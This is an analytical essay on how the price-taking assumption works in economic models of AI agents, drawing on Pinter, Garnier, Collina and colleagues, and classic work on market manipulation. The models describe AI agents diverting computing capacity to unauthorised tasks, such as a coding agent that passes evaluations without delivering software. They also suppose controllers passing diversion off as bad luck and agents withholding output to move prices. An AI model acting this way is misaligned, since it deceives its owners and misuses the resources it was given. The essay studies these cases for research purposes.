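# AI agents as price-takers, and what that assumption hides about manipulation of shared signals

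## Prices as shared signals, and what it means to take them as given

A price-taker is an agent that decides how much to buy, sell or produce as if it had no effect on the price. Most textbook models of competitive markets make this assumption, and economists now apply it to AI agents, meaning software systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy of very many small firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from their owners' work to unauthorised tasks. Each agent takes wages, product prices and the risk of an economy-wide loss as given. Market prices then partly restrain the agents, because diversion lowers wages and so makes the remaining useful work more profitable. When Pinter drops the assumption and puts many firms' agents under a "common controller" that accounts for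 its effect on wages, diversion can rise or fall.

A price is also a shared signal, a public quantity that many agents help to form and learn from. If we assume that an agent is too small to move a price, we also assume, less obviously, that it cannot mislead anyone by moving it. Once an agent is large enough to move the price, several different kinds of behaviour become possible. People often call all of them "manipulation", but they need different models.

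### The two jobs of a price

One function of a price is to limit how much each agent can buy. At 4 dollars a unit, a buyer with 100 dollars can buy at most 25 units.

Prices also carry information. The classic account is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which starts from the premise that nobody holds all the knowledge an economy relies on. That knowledge is scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin disappears. The price of tin rises, its users economise on it, demand for substitutes grows, and the effects spread to other goods, though hardly anyone involved knows what started them. Hayek compared a producer watching prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

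Hayek thought it "very significant" that the users of tin need not know which of the two causes made it scarce. This lets the price system work with little information, but it also exposes the system to manipulation. Tin users who see only the price cannot tell whether a mine has flooded or a trader is buying up tin to make it look scarce, so they would cut back in either case.

Economists later formalised the way prices convey information as the rational expectations equilibrium. Dubey, Geanakoplos and Shubik (1982) describe it clearly in *Revelation of Information in Strategic Market Games*, though their purpose is to criticise it. Each agent combines its private information with whatever it can deduce from the price, then chooses the best bundle it can afford at that price. The result is an equilibrium if total demand matches supply. Suppose only one trader knows whether the mine has flooded.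 If the equilibrium price is 10 when the mine works and 14 when it has flooded, everyone who sees a price of 14 knows about the flood.

A trader can infer the facts behind a price only by knowing which facts produce which price. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that this inference could fail in markets full of AI traders, because their information would enter prices through models that no human can interpret. This could happen without anyone intending harm. A manipulator, by contrast, needs other traders to keep making the inference, so that a price of 14 still makes them think of a flood.

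### Small agents and price-taking agents

Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, pointed out that economists at the time assumed each participant in perfect competition had negligible influence, but used models with finitely many participants, where no one's influence is exactly zero. He instead represented the traders as the points on a line, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1. Total demand is then an integral over the line, and changing the integrand at a single point doesn't change the integral. Each agent is therefore atomistic, meaning that its effect on any aggregate is zero. Pinter's firms are atomistic in this sense.

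An agent is atomistic if it is too small to affect prices, and a price-taker if it acts as though it can't affect them. An atomistic agent loses nothing by being a price-taker. A large agent can also be a price-taker, perhaps because it has never noticed its own influence, but it then forgoes profit.

Real agents lie somewhere in between, and the relevant quantity is price impact, the change in price caused by an agent's own order. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) gives two reasons why orders move prices. Intermediaries who take the other side at short notice want compensation for the risk and the capital, and this part of the impact fades. The lasting part exists only because other traders treat orders as information. They suspect that a buyer may know something, so they revise their own estimates of what the asset is worth.

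Aumann said the continuum is the wrong model where participants are not anonymous ("think of General Motors"), and suggested a mixed model in which some traders are points on the line and others are individually significant. In Aumann's continuum model, no single trader has influence, but a group can have it if the group makes up a positive share of the line and pools its resources. A million negligible AI agents under one operator could be such a group.

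*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) makes a related point without assuming an operator. It considers AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. These mistakes don't distort market prices if each agent has little effect on prices and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or a third party can steer them, prices may no longer reflect what people want, even if each agent alone has little effect on them.

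### N equal sellers

A small example shows how much the assumption matters. $N$ sellers offer the same good, and each has the same constant unit cost $c$. Buyers will pay $P = a - bQ$ per unit when the total on sale is $Q$. Everyone knows $a$, $b$ and $c$.

If the sellers are price-takers, the price has to equal $c$. At any higher price each would want to sell without limit, and at any lower price none would sell.

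If they know that they move the price, the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined it as a list of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. No player gains by departing alone. Seller $i$ earns

$$q_i\,(a - bq_i - bQ_{-i}) - c\,q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is its own output and $Q_{-i}$ is everyone else's. Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ to zero gives $a - 2bq_i - bQ_{-i} - c = 0$. As the sellers are identical, $Q_{-i} = (N-1)q_i$, and so

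$$q_i = \frac{a-c}{(N+1)\,b}, \qquad P = \frac{a+Nc}{N+1} = c + \frac{a-c}{N+1}.$$

This is Cournot's model of competition in quantities. Osborne works through it in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium* with $a = 120$, $b = 1$ and $c = 30$, so the price-taking outcome is a price of 30 and a total output of 90. Suppose the sellers split that output equally, so that none makes a profit. The last column of the table below shows what one seller would then earn if it alone noticed its effect on the price and cut its output accordingly.

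| Sellers | Output of each | Nash price | Excess over unit cost | Gain to the only seller that notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.00 | 60.00 | 100% | 506.25 |
| 10 | 8.18 | 38.18 | 27% | 20.25 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 30.89 | 3% | 0.20 |

With two sellers, the price-taking model's prediction of the price is off by half. With a hundred, it is nearly right, and a seller that ignores its own influence loses almost nothing. Osborne gives a more general defence of the model. If anyone can enter the industry and average costs are U-shaped, total output in a Nash equilibrium falls short of the competitive level by at most the efficient output of a single firm. Price-taking is a reasonable approximation when that output is small relative to the whole market.

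The $N$ in the formula counts decision-makers. If two controllers each ran fifty of the hundred sellers, the price would be 60. If one controller ran fifty and the other fifty stayed independent, the price would be only 31.73, because the independents in this example can expand at constant cost and replace most of the output the controller holds back. Common control therefore doesn't guarantee influence over the price, since that influence also depends on how the other sellers can respond.

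The example also shows that moving a price is different from misleading people with it. Suppose an outsider tries to infer the unit cost from a price of 60. An outsider who believes the sellers are price-takers will infer a cost of 60, twice the true figure. One who knows that there are two sellers playing Cournot's game can run the formula backwards and get the correct cost of 30. The sellers influence the price equally in both cases, so whether the price misleads the outsider depends on the outsider's model of the market.

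### What a large agent can do

The most ordinary use of price impact is to trade less, or sometimes more, to get better terms. This is an exercise of market power, which is the ability to gain by taking one's own price impact into account, whether or not that misleads anyone. The usual antitrust definition is slightly narrower. *Market Power and Antitrust Enforcement* (2019) gives it as the ability to raise price profitably above the competitive level. The two sellers who hold the price at 60 have market power under either definition, though they deceive nobody.

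An agent can also hold back trades to keep what it knows out of the price. A trader who has learned of the flooded mine might buy tin in small lots over several weeks so that nobody catches on. From outside, this concealment can look exactly like thrift about price impact, and the orders may even be identical. Other people learn the truth later than they might have, but the trader has not set out to make them believe something false. (In the model of Dubey and colleagues, concealment of this sort can persist in equilibrium when traders are few, whereas in the continuum version prices typically give the information away.)

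Manipulation is acting to move a shared signal so that others draw a false inference from it, or so that a contract tied to it pays more. An example of the first kind is a trader with no news who buys tin so that others will suspect a flood, then sells to them at the higher price. This works only if other traders learn from the price.

A seller can profit from moving a price even if no one else reacts, provided it holds a contract tied to that price. Suppose one of the hundred sellers, in the case where price-taking looked harmless, also has a side contract that pays it the amount by which the market price exceeds 30.89, on ten units. If it withholds its whole output while the others carry on as before, it loses a profit of 0.79, but the price rises by 0.89 and the contract pays 8.91. *Defining Market Manipulation in a Post-REMIT World* (2011), a discussion paper on energy trading, describes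 this pattern as deliberately losing money on trades that make a price in order to benefit positions that take it. The paper holds that a trader can do this without market power. That is right in the antitrust sense, since the trades that move the price lose money on their own, but in the wider sense the trader does have market power, because it can move the price and profit through the contract.

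Finally, several agents can keep profits high together. The two sellers earn 1,800 between them in the Nash equilibrium. If they cut their combined output to 45, the price rises to 75 and they earn 2,025. Either could then earn more by selling more, so they need a reason to hold back, typically the prospect of retaliation in later rounds. If they sustain the arrangement without an agreement or communication, it is tacit collusion. This is not in itself manipulation, because buyers may know why they are paying 75, but colluding traders could also manipulate a price.

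Pirrong draws the lines differently, defining price manipulation as intentional conduct that makes prices diverge from their competitive level and counting corners among its main forms. In a corner, a trader holds claims to more of a commodity than is available at the place of delivery, and makes the people who owe the commodity pay a high price to get out of their contracts. A corner is a use of market power, but it falls under the second half of the definition above because contracts are tied to the price it affects.

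In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) define manipulation more narrowly. They would reserve the term for schemes that both make prices less accurate and make it harder for others to trade. They regard routine market power as benign, and even bluffing, where a trader with good news mixes some sell orders in with its purchases. Bluffing meets the definition used above, since the sales are meant to mislead others. But Kyle and Viswanathan are asking what the law should forbid, and behaviour can fit a description of manipulation without being illegal or, on balance, harmful.

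A model can allow for market power without allowing for manipulation. In the $N$-seller example, every seller knows that it moves the price, but nobody learns anything from the price and there are no side contracts. Similarly, Pinter's common controller considers its effect on its firms' wage bill and on their exposure to a common loss, but not what other people might conclude from the wage. Replacing small agents with a large one is therefore only part of the fix.

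For some agents, markets and signals, the price-taking assumption leaves out an effect large enough to change a model's conclusions, but we cannot identify these cases from an agent's market share alone. The seller with the side contract makes about one per cent of total output, and a model that treats it as a price-taker will come within a few per cent of the right price while missing the seller's main reason for moving that price. We also need to know who makes the agent's decisions and how many other agents they decide for, which contracts have payments that depend on the price, and whether the people who read the price can work out what moved it.

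## Models of AI agents that take prices as given

Pinter solves the same economy with and without the price-taking assumption, which helps show what the assumption does in a model of AI agents.

### One agent's choice

In the benchmark version, each firm owns computing capacity $A$ and delegates it to an AI agent. The agent puts $a$ into useful work and diverts $b$ to an unauthorised task, so $a + b = A$. The running example is a coding agent that spends capacity on passing performance evaluations without delivering the software. The owner then hires labour $L$ at the going wage and produces

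$$y = zL^{\ell}a^{\gamma},$$

where $z$ is productivity. One per cent more labour raises output by about $\ell$ per cent, and one per cent more useful AI work raises it by about $\gamma$ per cent. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

Diversion can also hurt everyone at once. If total diversion across all firms is $X$, then with probability $q(X) = 1 - e^{-\xi X}$ a common event destroys part of the economy's output, and people keep only a fraction $\rho$ of their income. Pinter's reasons for this assumption are that an agent's unauthorised actions can damage systems outside its own firm, and that a disruption at one firm can spread through systems that many firms share. The share of profit that owners can expect to keep is

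$$m(X) = 1 - q(X) + \rho\, q(X).$$

The agent chooses $b$ to maximise

$$m(X)\,\Pi(A-b;\,w) + f(b), \qquad f(b) = \psi \log(1 + b/b_0).$$

$\Pi$ is the firm's profit when the wage is $w$, and $f$ is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The weight $\psi$ says how much the agent cares about the score, and the logarithm makes each extra unit of diversion worth less than the one before. The agent stops diverting when the expected profit it would lose on one more unit equals the gain in its score:

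$$m(X)\,\Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b},$$

with $\Pi_a$ the extra profit from one more unit of useful work.

The price-taking assumption applies to both $w$ and $X$, which the agent treats as fixed. This is correct because each firm is too small to affect either one.

### How wages restrain the agents

If all the agents divert more, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms want to hire all of them again. Output and total profit are lower, but an extra unit of useful work is worth more, both because useful work is scarcer and because the labour that goes with it is cheaper. Each agent therefore loses more by diverting. Pinter calls this the price-discipline channel.

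The change in the wage provides only part of the restraint on diversion. In an example with $\ell = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, every agent raises its diversion from 10 to 30 per cent of capacity. If the wage stayed fixed, the extra profit from a unit of useful work would rise by about 18 per cent, because each firm would have less useful work done. The wage in fact falls by about 5 per cent, which brings the rise to 22 per cent. Most of the restraint in this example therefore comes from diminishing returns inside the firm, and the fall in the wage adds a modest amount.

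As long as the probability of a common loss is fixed, these forces lead to exactly one equilibrium.

### How common risk weakens the restraint

More diversion also makes a common loss more likely, so owners expect to keep less of their profit. The loss doesn't affect the agent's score. A coding agent, for example, gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster wipes out the firm's income tomorrow. When $m$ falls, useful work therefore becomes less attractive relative to diversion, and agents divert still more. This aggregate-risk channel depends entirely on the agent's score being safer than the firm's income, and Pinter notes that it disappears if a loss would cut both by the same proportion.

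The two channels together can produce several equilibria, which are levels of diversion that agents expect and that their choices then bring about. Pinter gives an example with three. It sets capacity, productivity and labour supply to 1, the risk parameters to $\xi = 5$ and $\rho = 0.01$, and the parameters of the agent's score to $\psi = 0.023$ and $b_0 = 0.1$. The exponents in production are $\gamma = 0.2$ for useful AI work and $\ell = 0.4$ for labour. The diversion levels below are Pinter's, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

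| Diversion | Probability of a common loss | Share of profit owners expect to keep | Output before any loss | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.398 |
| 0.35 | 83% | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.367 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.264 |

The agents have the same preferences in all three rows. If they expect little diversion, they expect owners to keep most of their profit, so they favor useful work and divert little. If they expect a near-certain disaster, they see little value in earning profit and devote most of their capacity to the score. The middle equilibrium is fragile because small errors in expectations grow when agents act on them, whereas such errors die out around the other two.

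These parameters are extreme. A common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, and the chance of such a loss is 14 per cent even in the good equilibrium. The outcome also depends heavily on $\psi$. With the other parameters unchanged, nobody diverts anything when $\psi$ is below about 0.017, so an agent can have a misaligned objective and never act on it. Above about 0.027, only the high-diversion equilibrium exists.

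### What the benchmark is good for

Models with price-taking agents show what prices do when nobody is trying to exploit them. If a lower wage reduces diversion in the benchmark, no agent lowered the wage for that purpose. Pinter starts with an economy in which wages are the only prices that adjust, and says this is enough to show their disciplining role.

Some of the results are hard to guess without such a model. Owners who take wages and risk as given may install too much AI capacity. In one worked example, they choose 1 unit, while human welfare is highest at 0.86. With two sectors, adding capacity can instead raise welfare. If makers of consumer devices get more AI capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which draws software agents back to useful work. In 25 of the 27 parameter combinations that Pinter tried, a small expansion of one of the two sectors raised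 welfare.

Owners can even spend too much on checking their agents. When all firms check more, useful production expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than it expected at the old wage. If there is no common risk, everyone would be better off with slightly less checking. All of these results hold even if no agent considers its influence on the market.

The assumption also keeps the mathematics manageable. When Pinter drops it and models large controllers, there is still a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, provided the probability of loss is fixed. If that probability depends on diversion, a controller's objective may have several peaks, so a choice that no small change would improve may still be worse than a distant alternative. The appendix gives a condition under which an equilibrium exists, but does not show that it is the only one. For the 21 cases in the chart,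 Pinter had to search numerically for profitable deviations, and found none.

### A controller that knows its own size

In the version with common control, Pinter divides the firms into $N$ equal groups and gives each group's AI capacity to one controller, which might be an outside provider that several software companies use. Each controller has a share $\alpha = 1/N$ of the economy. Its objective is the sum of its clients' profits and scores, and it accounts for the effect of its choices on wages and risk. The owners still hire workers competitively.

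When all the controllers choose the same positive level of diversion, the condition for their choice is

$$\frac{\psi}{b_0+b} = m\,\frac{\gamma Y}{a}\left[\,1 - \ell\alpha + \frac{\alpha(1-\ell)\,e\,a}{\gamma}\right].$$

$Y$ is total output, and $e$ is the proportional fall in $m$ for each extra unit of diversion, so a high $e$ means diversion quickly reduces the profit that owners can expect to keep. The last two terms in the bracket vanish as $\alpha$ approaches zero, which leaves the price-taker's condition, since $\Pi_a$ equals $\gamma Y/a$ in equilibrium.

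The term $-\ell\alpha$ is the wage-bill effect. One more unit of useful work adds $\gamma Y/a$ to output. Workers receive a share $\ell$ of all output, so the economy's wage bill rises by $\ell\gamma Y/a$. The controller's clients employ a share $\alpha$ of the workers, so they pay $\ell\alpha\gamma Y/a$ of that. A price-taking agent ignores this cost, but a controller counts it, so it finds useful work less profitable and diverts more. This is ordinary market power, like that of a large seller who holds back output, except that the controller holds back useful work and gains from cheaper labour. The saving is a transfer from workers to owners, so people as a group gain nothing from it.

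The term $\alpha(1-\ell)ea/\gamma$ represents risk internalisation. Total profit is $(1-\ell)Y$, and the controller's clients earn a share $\alpha$ of it. One more unit of diversion reduces the profit they can expect to keep by $m\,e\,\alpha(1-\ell)Y$. A price-taking agent ignores this loss too, because one firm's diversion hardly changes the risk. A controller diverts less because it takes its own clients' loss into account.

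At a given allocation, risk internalisation outweighs the wage-bill effect when

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\ell)\,e\,a}{\gamma} > \ell\alpha, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e\,a > \frac{\ell\gamma}{1-\ell}.$$

With $\ell = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, the threshold is $0.08/0.6$, or about 0.133. It does not depend on the controller's share, which determines how far the controller departs from price-taking but not in which direction.

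The next table shows one case on each side of the threshold, one with a low value of $\xi$ and one with a high value. The numbers are separate calculations from Pinter's equations, not results in the paper. The other parameters come from the paper's chart of common control and match the three-equilibrium example, except that $\psi$ is 0.12 and $\rho$ is 0.5.

| | $\xi = 0.2$ | $\xi = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
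| $e\,a$ with price-taking agents | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Diversion with price-taking agents | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Diversion with two controllers | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Diversion with one controller | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Probability of a common loss, price-taking agents | 7% | 58% |
| Probability of a common loss, one controller | 8% | 18% |

A modeller who assumes price-taking predicts too little diversion when risk responds weakly to diversion, and far too much when it responds strongly. The overprediction is even more striking in the three-equilibrium example, where a single controller of the whole economy would divert nothing. By the agents' own standard, the equilibrium with 87 per cent diversion yields a total of about 0.06 per firm, against 0.52 in the good equilibrium. Small agents can get stuck in the high-diversion equilibrium because none of them can lower the risk alone.

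There is little evidence on which side of the threshold a real economy would fall. As a stopgap, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to assess a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. The models' central answers imply a single equilibrium in which agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity. Pinter set $\ell = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the threshold 0.15. All twelve sets of answers give an $e\,a$ below 0.04, so on these guesses common control makes diversion worse.

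Common control could make diversion a good deal worse. With the first set of answers from Claude, price-taking agents divert 2.0 per cent. Solving the controller's condition with the same inputs gives 2.3 per cent with a hundred controllers, 5.1 per cent with ten and about 45 per cent with one. Price-taking is therefore a good approximation with a hundred controllers, but with ten it misses more than half of the diversion. These figures depend heavily on $b_0$, which Pinter imposed and did not ask the models about. If $b_0$ is a tenth as large and $\psi$ is adjusted so that price-takers still divert 2 per cent, ten controllers divert only 2.6 per cent and a single controller about 14 per cent. The two worst scenarios from the language models, with loss probabilities of 68 and 83 per cent, fall on the other side of the threshold, where common control would reduce diversion.

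All of this assumes that the controller cares about its clients' profits. A controller that cared only about the scores would ignore wages and risk and divert everything.

### A wage that misleads nobody

The controller can move the wage but cannot deceive anyone by doing so. In Pinter's economy, the wage is a fixed share of output per worker, and output depends only on useful AI work for a given productivity and number of workers. Anyone who knows the model can therefore calculate from the wage how much capacity agents are diverting. In the three-equilibrium example, a wage of 0.264 implies that output is 0.66 and agents are diverting 87 per cent of capacity.

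Suppose that productivity could also change and only the controller could observe it. A wage of 0.264 might then result from 87 per cent diversion, or from 3 per cent diversion in a year when productivity had fallen by a third. People who saw only the wage could not tell which, just as Hayek's tin users cannot tell whether tin is scarce because of a new use or a lost source. A controller could pass off diversion as bad luck, and it might choose how much to divert partly to influence what people infer from the wage.

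Nothing like this happens in the extension, because no one in it has private information. Pinter acknowledges this gap in the conclusion and asks how AI agents would use an information advantage if they could also influence prices. He points to models that combine the two, including Kyle's 1985 model of insider trading.

### Agents that take prices from an orchestrator

Price-taking also appears in work on coordinating AI agents within a single system. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (Garnier, 2026) treats a group of language-model agents as an economy. A central program, the orchestrator, decides which agents to call and in what order. Each agent is a "firm" that supplies a stream of performance over time, measured on several dimensions, and chooses the stream worth most at the prices it faces. The orchestrator is the only consumer, and it chooses the routing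 it prefers among those it can afford. In equilibrium, every agent supplies exactly what the orchestrator demands.

Unlike Pinter's benchmark, Garnier's economy has a finite number of agents, each with its own set of prices and all selling to one buyer. Each agent is the only seller of what it makes, and textbook economics would not treat such a seller as a price-taker. The price-taking assumption therefore has to rest on the system's design. That may be reasonable, because software computes the prices as internal weights, and an agent with fixed parameters and no stake in its revenue has no reason to influence them.

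An agent with a stake in the prices could influence them quite easily. In Garnier's procedure, the software raises a price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when supply exceeds demand, then rescales all the prices to add up to one. An agent that held back some of its output would create a shortage of its own service, which would tend to raise its own price in the next round and, through the rescaling, lower the other agents' prices. Garnier lists strategic agents and unequal information as open questions, and suggests handling the first by combining general equilibrium with game theory.

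The existence proof also has a problem. Garnier states that the procedure settles only where every agent is maximising profit. But the rule for updating supply moves each agent's output towards the orchestrator's demand, and contains no step in which the agent compares profits. The definition of equilibrium requires agents to respond to prices, and the algorithm doesn't obviously make them do so.

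### AI providers that compete to persuade

Other researchers start from agents that account for their own influence. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI models before making a decision. Each model's provider wants to steer the decision its own way. The providers first commit to rules for how their models will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user sees the rules, talks to each model separately, and then does what seems best. The providers choose their rules in a Nash equilibrium, so each accounts for its effect on what the user will do.

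The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' preferences comes close to the user's own, even if no single provider's preferences do. One example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each model is meant to help the patient get well, but is also biased towards its sponsor's drug. Because one sponsor's gain is another's loss, these biases cancel in the average and leave only the concern for the patient's health.

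Suppose that, in some equilibrium, the doctor learns much less than an honest model would have revealed. Any provider could switch to the honest rule, and the doctor would then do better. Because the average of the providers' preferences matches the doctor's, the switch would also raise the providers' average payoff, so at least one of them would gain by switching. This contradicts the assumption of a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by switching alone. The argument requires the doctor to make the same decision whichever provider switches, which holds if an honest model can convey the best action. Collina and colleagues conclude that if the average of the providers' preferences matches the user's to within $\varepsilon$, the user gets within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned model would provide.

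Collina and colleagues tested whether such averages exist by generating 100 variants of a prompt for judging ethical scenarios and 100 for rating films. The best weighted average of the answers had a squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single variant on the ethical scenarios and 71 per cent lower on the films. This supports the assumption about preferences, but it provides little evidence on whether real providers would reach the equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues say may be computationally infeasible.

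This model comes closer to describing manipulation than Pinter's does, because the providers hold information that the user lacks and choose what to reveal. But it leaves out the distortion of signals that many people read, because the conversations are private and there are no prices. It also rules out systematic deception. A provider can withhold information, but the user knows every provider's rule and draws correct conclusions from the models' messages. The protection also depends on the providers deciding separately. If one drug company controlled all the models, there would be only one set of preferences to average, and it would include the company's bias.

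### Agents that bid and bargain

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe markets in which AI agents trade with one another faster than people can supervise, though they offer no formal model. They expect these agents to bid, negotiate and sometimes exploit each other's weaknesses, so the agents are not price-takers. They also expect unequal abilities to matter, citing early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

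One of their proposals nevertheless needs agents to behave rather like price-takers. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the users' assistants would spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is that no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The bids would set the prices, each one "ideally reflecting the strength of user demand". But an assistant that expects its bid to affect the price has a reason to make a bid that doesn't reflect its user's demand. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that more capable agents may find more effective bidding strategies, which would undo the fairness that equal budgets are meant to provide.

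A similar difficulty arises in their example of two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation, where one pays the other to give way. Unless something verifies what each user wants, an assistant could ask for the room only in order to be paid for giving it up. The other assistant would mistake that request for real demand.

Tomašev and colleagues propose requiring each account to prove that it belongs to a unique human, so that a single actor cannot collect several budgets by creating fake identities. This check would not reveal whether a thousand real people's assistants all get their bidding decisions from the same provider, as with Pinter's common controller.

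## What changes when traders know they move the price

In an auction among AI assistants, the bids determine the price. Rational expectations equilibrium specifies which price goes with each state of the world and what traders can infer from that price, but not how traders' actions make the price depend on the state. Dubey and colleagues regard this omission as the concept's main flaw. Hayek wanted to know how a market brings scattered knowledge together, and an equilibrium that starts with the knowledge already in the price cannot explain that.

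### The paradox of a fully revealing price

Suppose a tin trader pays for a survey and learns that the mine has flooded. In a rational expectations equilibrium, the price reveals the flood to everyone who sees it. The trader then has no advantage over people who paid nothing, so nobody would pay for a survey. But if nobody does, the price contains no information, and a trader could profit by ordering one. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) concludes that such a market has no competitive equilibrium.

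They avoided the paradox by adding noise. In their model, each trader can pay $c$ to learn the predictable part of an asset's return. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so traders who have not paid cannot tell whether a high price reflects good news or a small supply. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks, until traders do equally well either way. At that point

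$$1-\rho^2=\frac{e^{2ac}-1}{v}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the price and the information that traders can buy, $a$ is their risk aversion, and $v$ is the variance of the predictable part of the return divided by that of the unpredictable part. With $a = 1$ and $v = 1$, cutting the cost of information from 0.1 to 0.05 raises $\rho^2$ from 0.78 to 0.89, so prices in this model would become more informative if AI made research cheaper. The randomness of supply doesn't appear in the formula because when supply is noisier, just enough additional traders buy the information to offset the noise.

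Even when information is free, prices may not fully reveal it. Dutta and Morris (1997), in *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, showed that full revelation also depends on every trader expecting exactly one price in each state. In their example, two traders each know something the other does not. If both believe that a certain uninformative price could occur in any state, that price clears the market whenever it occurs, and neither trader learns the other's information from it.

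### A market in which bids form the price

Grossman and Stiglitz's traders are still price-takers. Dubey and colleagues instead use a strategic market game, a model of trade in which bids and offers form the price by an explicit rule that the agents know. In their version, which they take from Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, all the goods go up for sale and each buyer bids a sum of money. The price is

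$$p = \frac{\text{total money bid}}{\text{total quantity offered}},$$

and a buyer who bids $b$ receives $b/p$ units. If two buyers bid 6 and 4 dollars for 20 units, the price is 0.50 and they get 12 and 8 units. If the first buyer bids 7 dollars instead, the price rises to 0.55 and the buyer gets 12.7 units, not the 14 that a price-taker would expect.

The game has two periods. In the first, traders bid using their private information. Everyone then sees the prices and bids again, for a new set of goods. A well-informed trader can profit in the first period before the price reveals the information, and this removes the paradox.

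Dubey and colleagues illustrate this with a good that is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. Half of a very large population of buyers know which it is, and there are 20 units for every pair of one informed and one uninformed buyer. A buyer with $x$ units gets $10 \ln x$ if the good is valuable and nothing if it is worthless, and pays its bid in either case. The informed bid 10 when the good is valuable and 0 when it is worthless. The uninformed have to bid the same amount in both cases, and choose 5. The price per unit is therefore 0.75 if the good is valuable and 0.25 if it is worthless, so it reveals which is true, but only after everyone has bid. On average the informed earn 7.951 and the uninformed 4.486.

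The same formulas show that the information is worth $5 \ln 2$, or about 3.47, to a single tiny buyer, however many others already have it. Each of these buyers is too small to move the price, but unlike the price-takers in a rational expectations equilibrium, they cannot see the price before they act.

Dubey and colleagues prove that with a continuum of traders, first-period prices almost always reveal everything the traders jointly know. The exceptions require a coincidence in the traders' endowments or preferences. With finitely many traders, there are also equilibria in which some traders hide what they know, and these equilibria survive small changes in endowments and preferences. In a 1985 revision, published in a journal in 1987, they show that a broad range of other games share the properties of their continuum model.

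One objection is that real traders can make their orders depend on the price by submitting a schedule of how much they would buy at each price. Dubey and colleagues reply that nobody could do the calculations such a game requires, and that much trade doesn't work this way. A farmer who has grown wheat, for example, will bring it to market whatever the price. The calculation argument is weaker when the traders are software. *Strategic market games with interim price information*, a later working paper, analyses a game in which traders submit schedules after receiving some information about the price.

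### One informed buyer and one uninformed buyer

Hiding information can pay when there are only two buyers, because each bid then moves the price. Dubey and colleagues' example uses the same good and the same 20 units. Suppose the informed buyer bids $b_1$ when the good is valuable and nothing when it is worthless, while the uninformed buyer bids $b$ in both cases. The informed buyer chooses $b_1$ to maximise

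$$10\ln\frac{20\,b_1}{b_1+b}-b_1,$$

and the uninformed buyer chooses $b$ to maximise

$$5\ln\frac{20\,b}{b_1+b}-b.$$

The 10 becomes a 5 because the uninformed buyer always pays its bid but benefits from the good only half the time. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $10b = b_1(b_1+b)$ and $5b_1 = b(b_1+b)$, so $b_1 = \sqrt{2}\,b$, with $b = 2.929$ and $b_1 = 4.142$. The table compares this case with those in which both buyers have the same information.

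| Who knows the state | Bids if the good is valuable | Bids if it is worthless | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither buyer | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 9.013 each |
| Both buyers | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 | 9.013 each |
| One buyer | 4.142 (informed) and 2.929 | 0 (informed) and 2.929 | 10.234 (informed) and 7.643 |

When both buyers know the state, they bid twice as much but half as often, and are no better off than when neither knows it. Each buyer still gains 1.221 from learning the state if the other does not know it, and 1.370 if the other does.

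Now suppose the market opens a second time with another 20 units. The state is the same, buyers cannot store the good, and the stakes are ten times as large. If the informed buyer uses its knowledge in the first period, the price is 0.354 when the good is valuable and 0.146 when it is worthless, so the other buyer learns the state before the second period. If the informed buyer instead acts as though it knew nothing and bids 2.5 in either state, the price is always 0.25 and the other buyer learns nothing.

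| First period | Informed buyer's total | Uninformed buyer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 10.234 + 90.13 = 100.364 | 7.643 + 90.13 = 97.773 |
| Conceal | 9.013 + 102.34 = 111.353 | 9.013 + 76.43 = 85.443 |

If the stakes in the second period are $k$ times those in the first, concealment changes the informed buyer's total by

$$(9.013+10.234k)-(10.234+9.013k)=1.221(k-1).$$

The informed buyer gains nothing from hiding its information when the stakes are equal ($k=1$), and its gain grows in proportion to any increase in $k$ above 1. The other buyer loses $1.370(k-1)$, slightly more than the informed buyer gains.

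A price of 0.25 is equally likely in both states, so the uninformed buyer cannot infer the state from it, even if they understand the informed buyer's whole scheme. The informed buyer withholds information but does not create a false belief.

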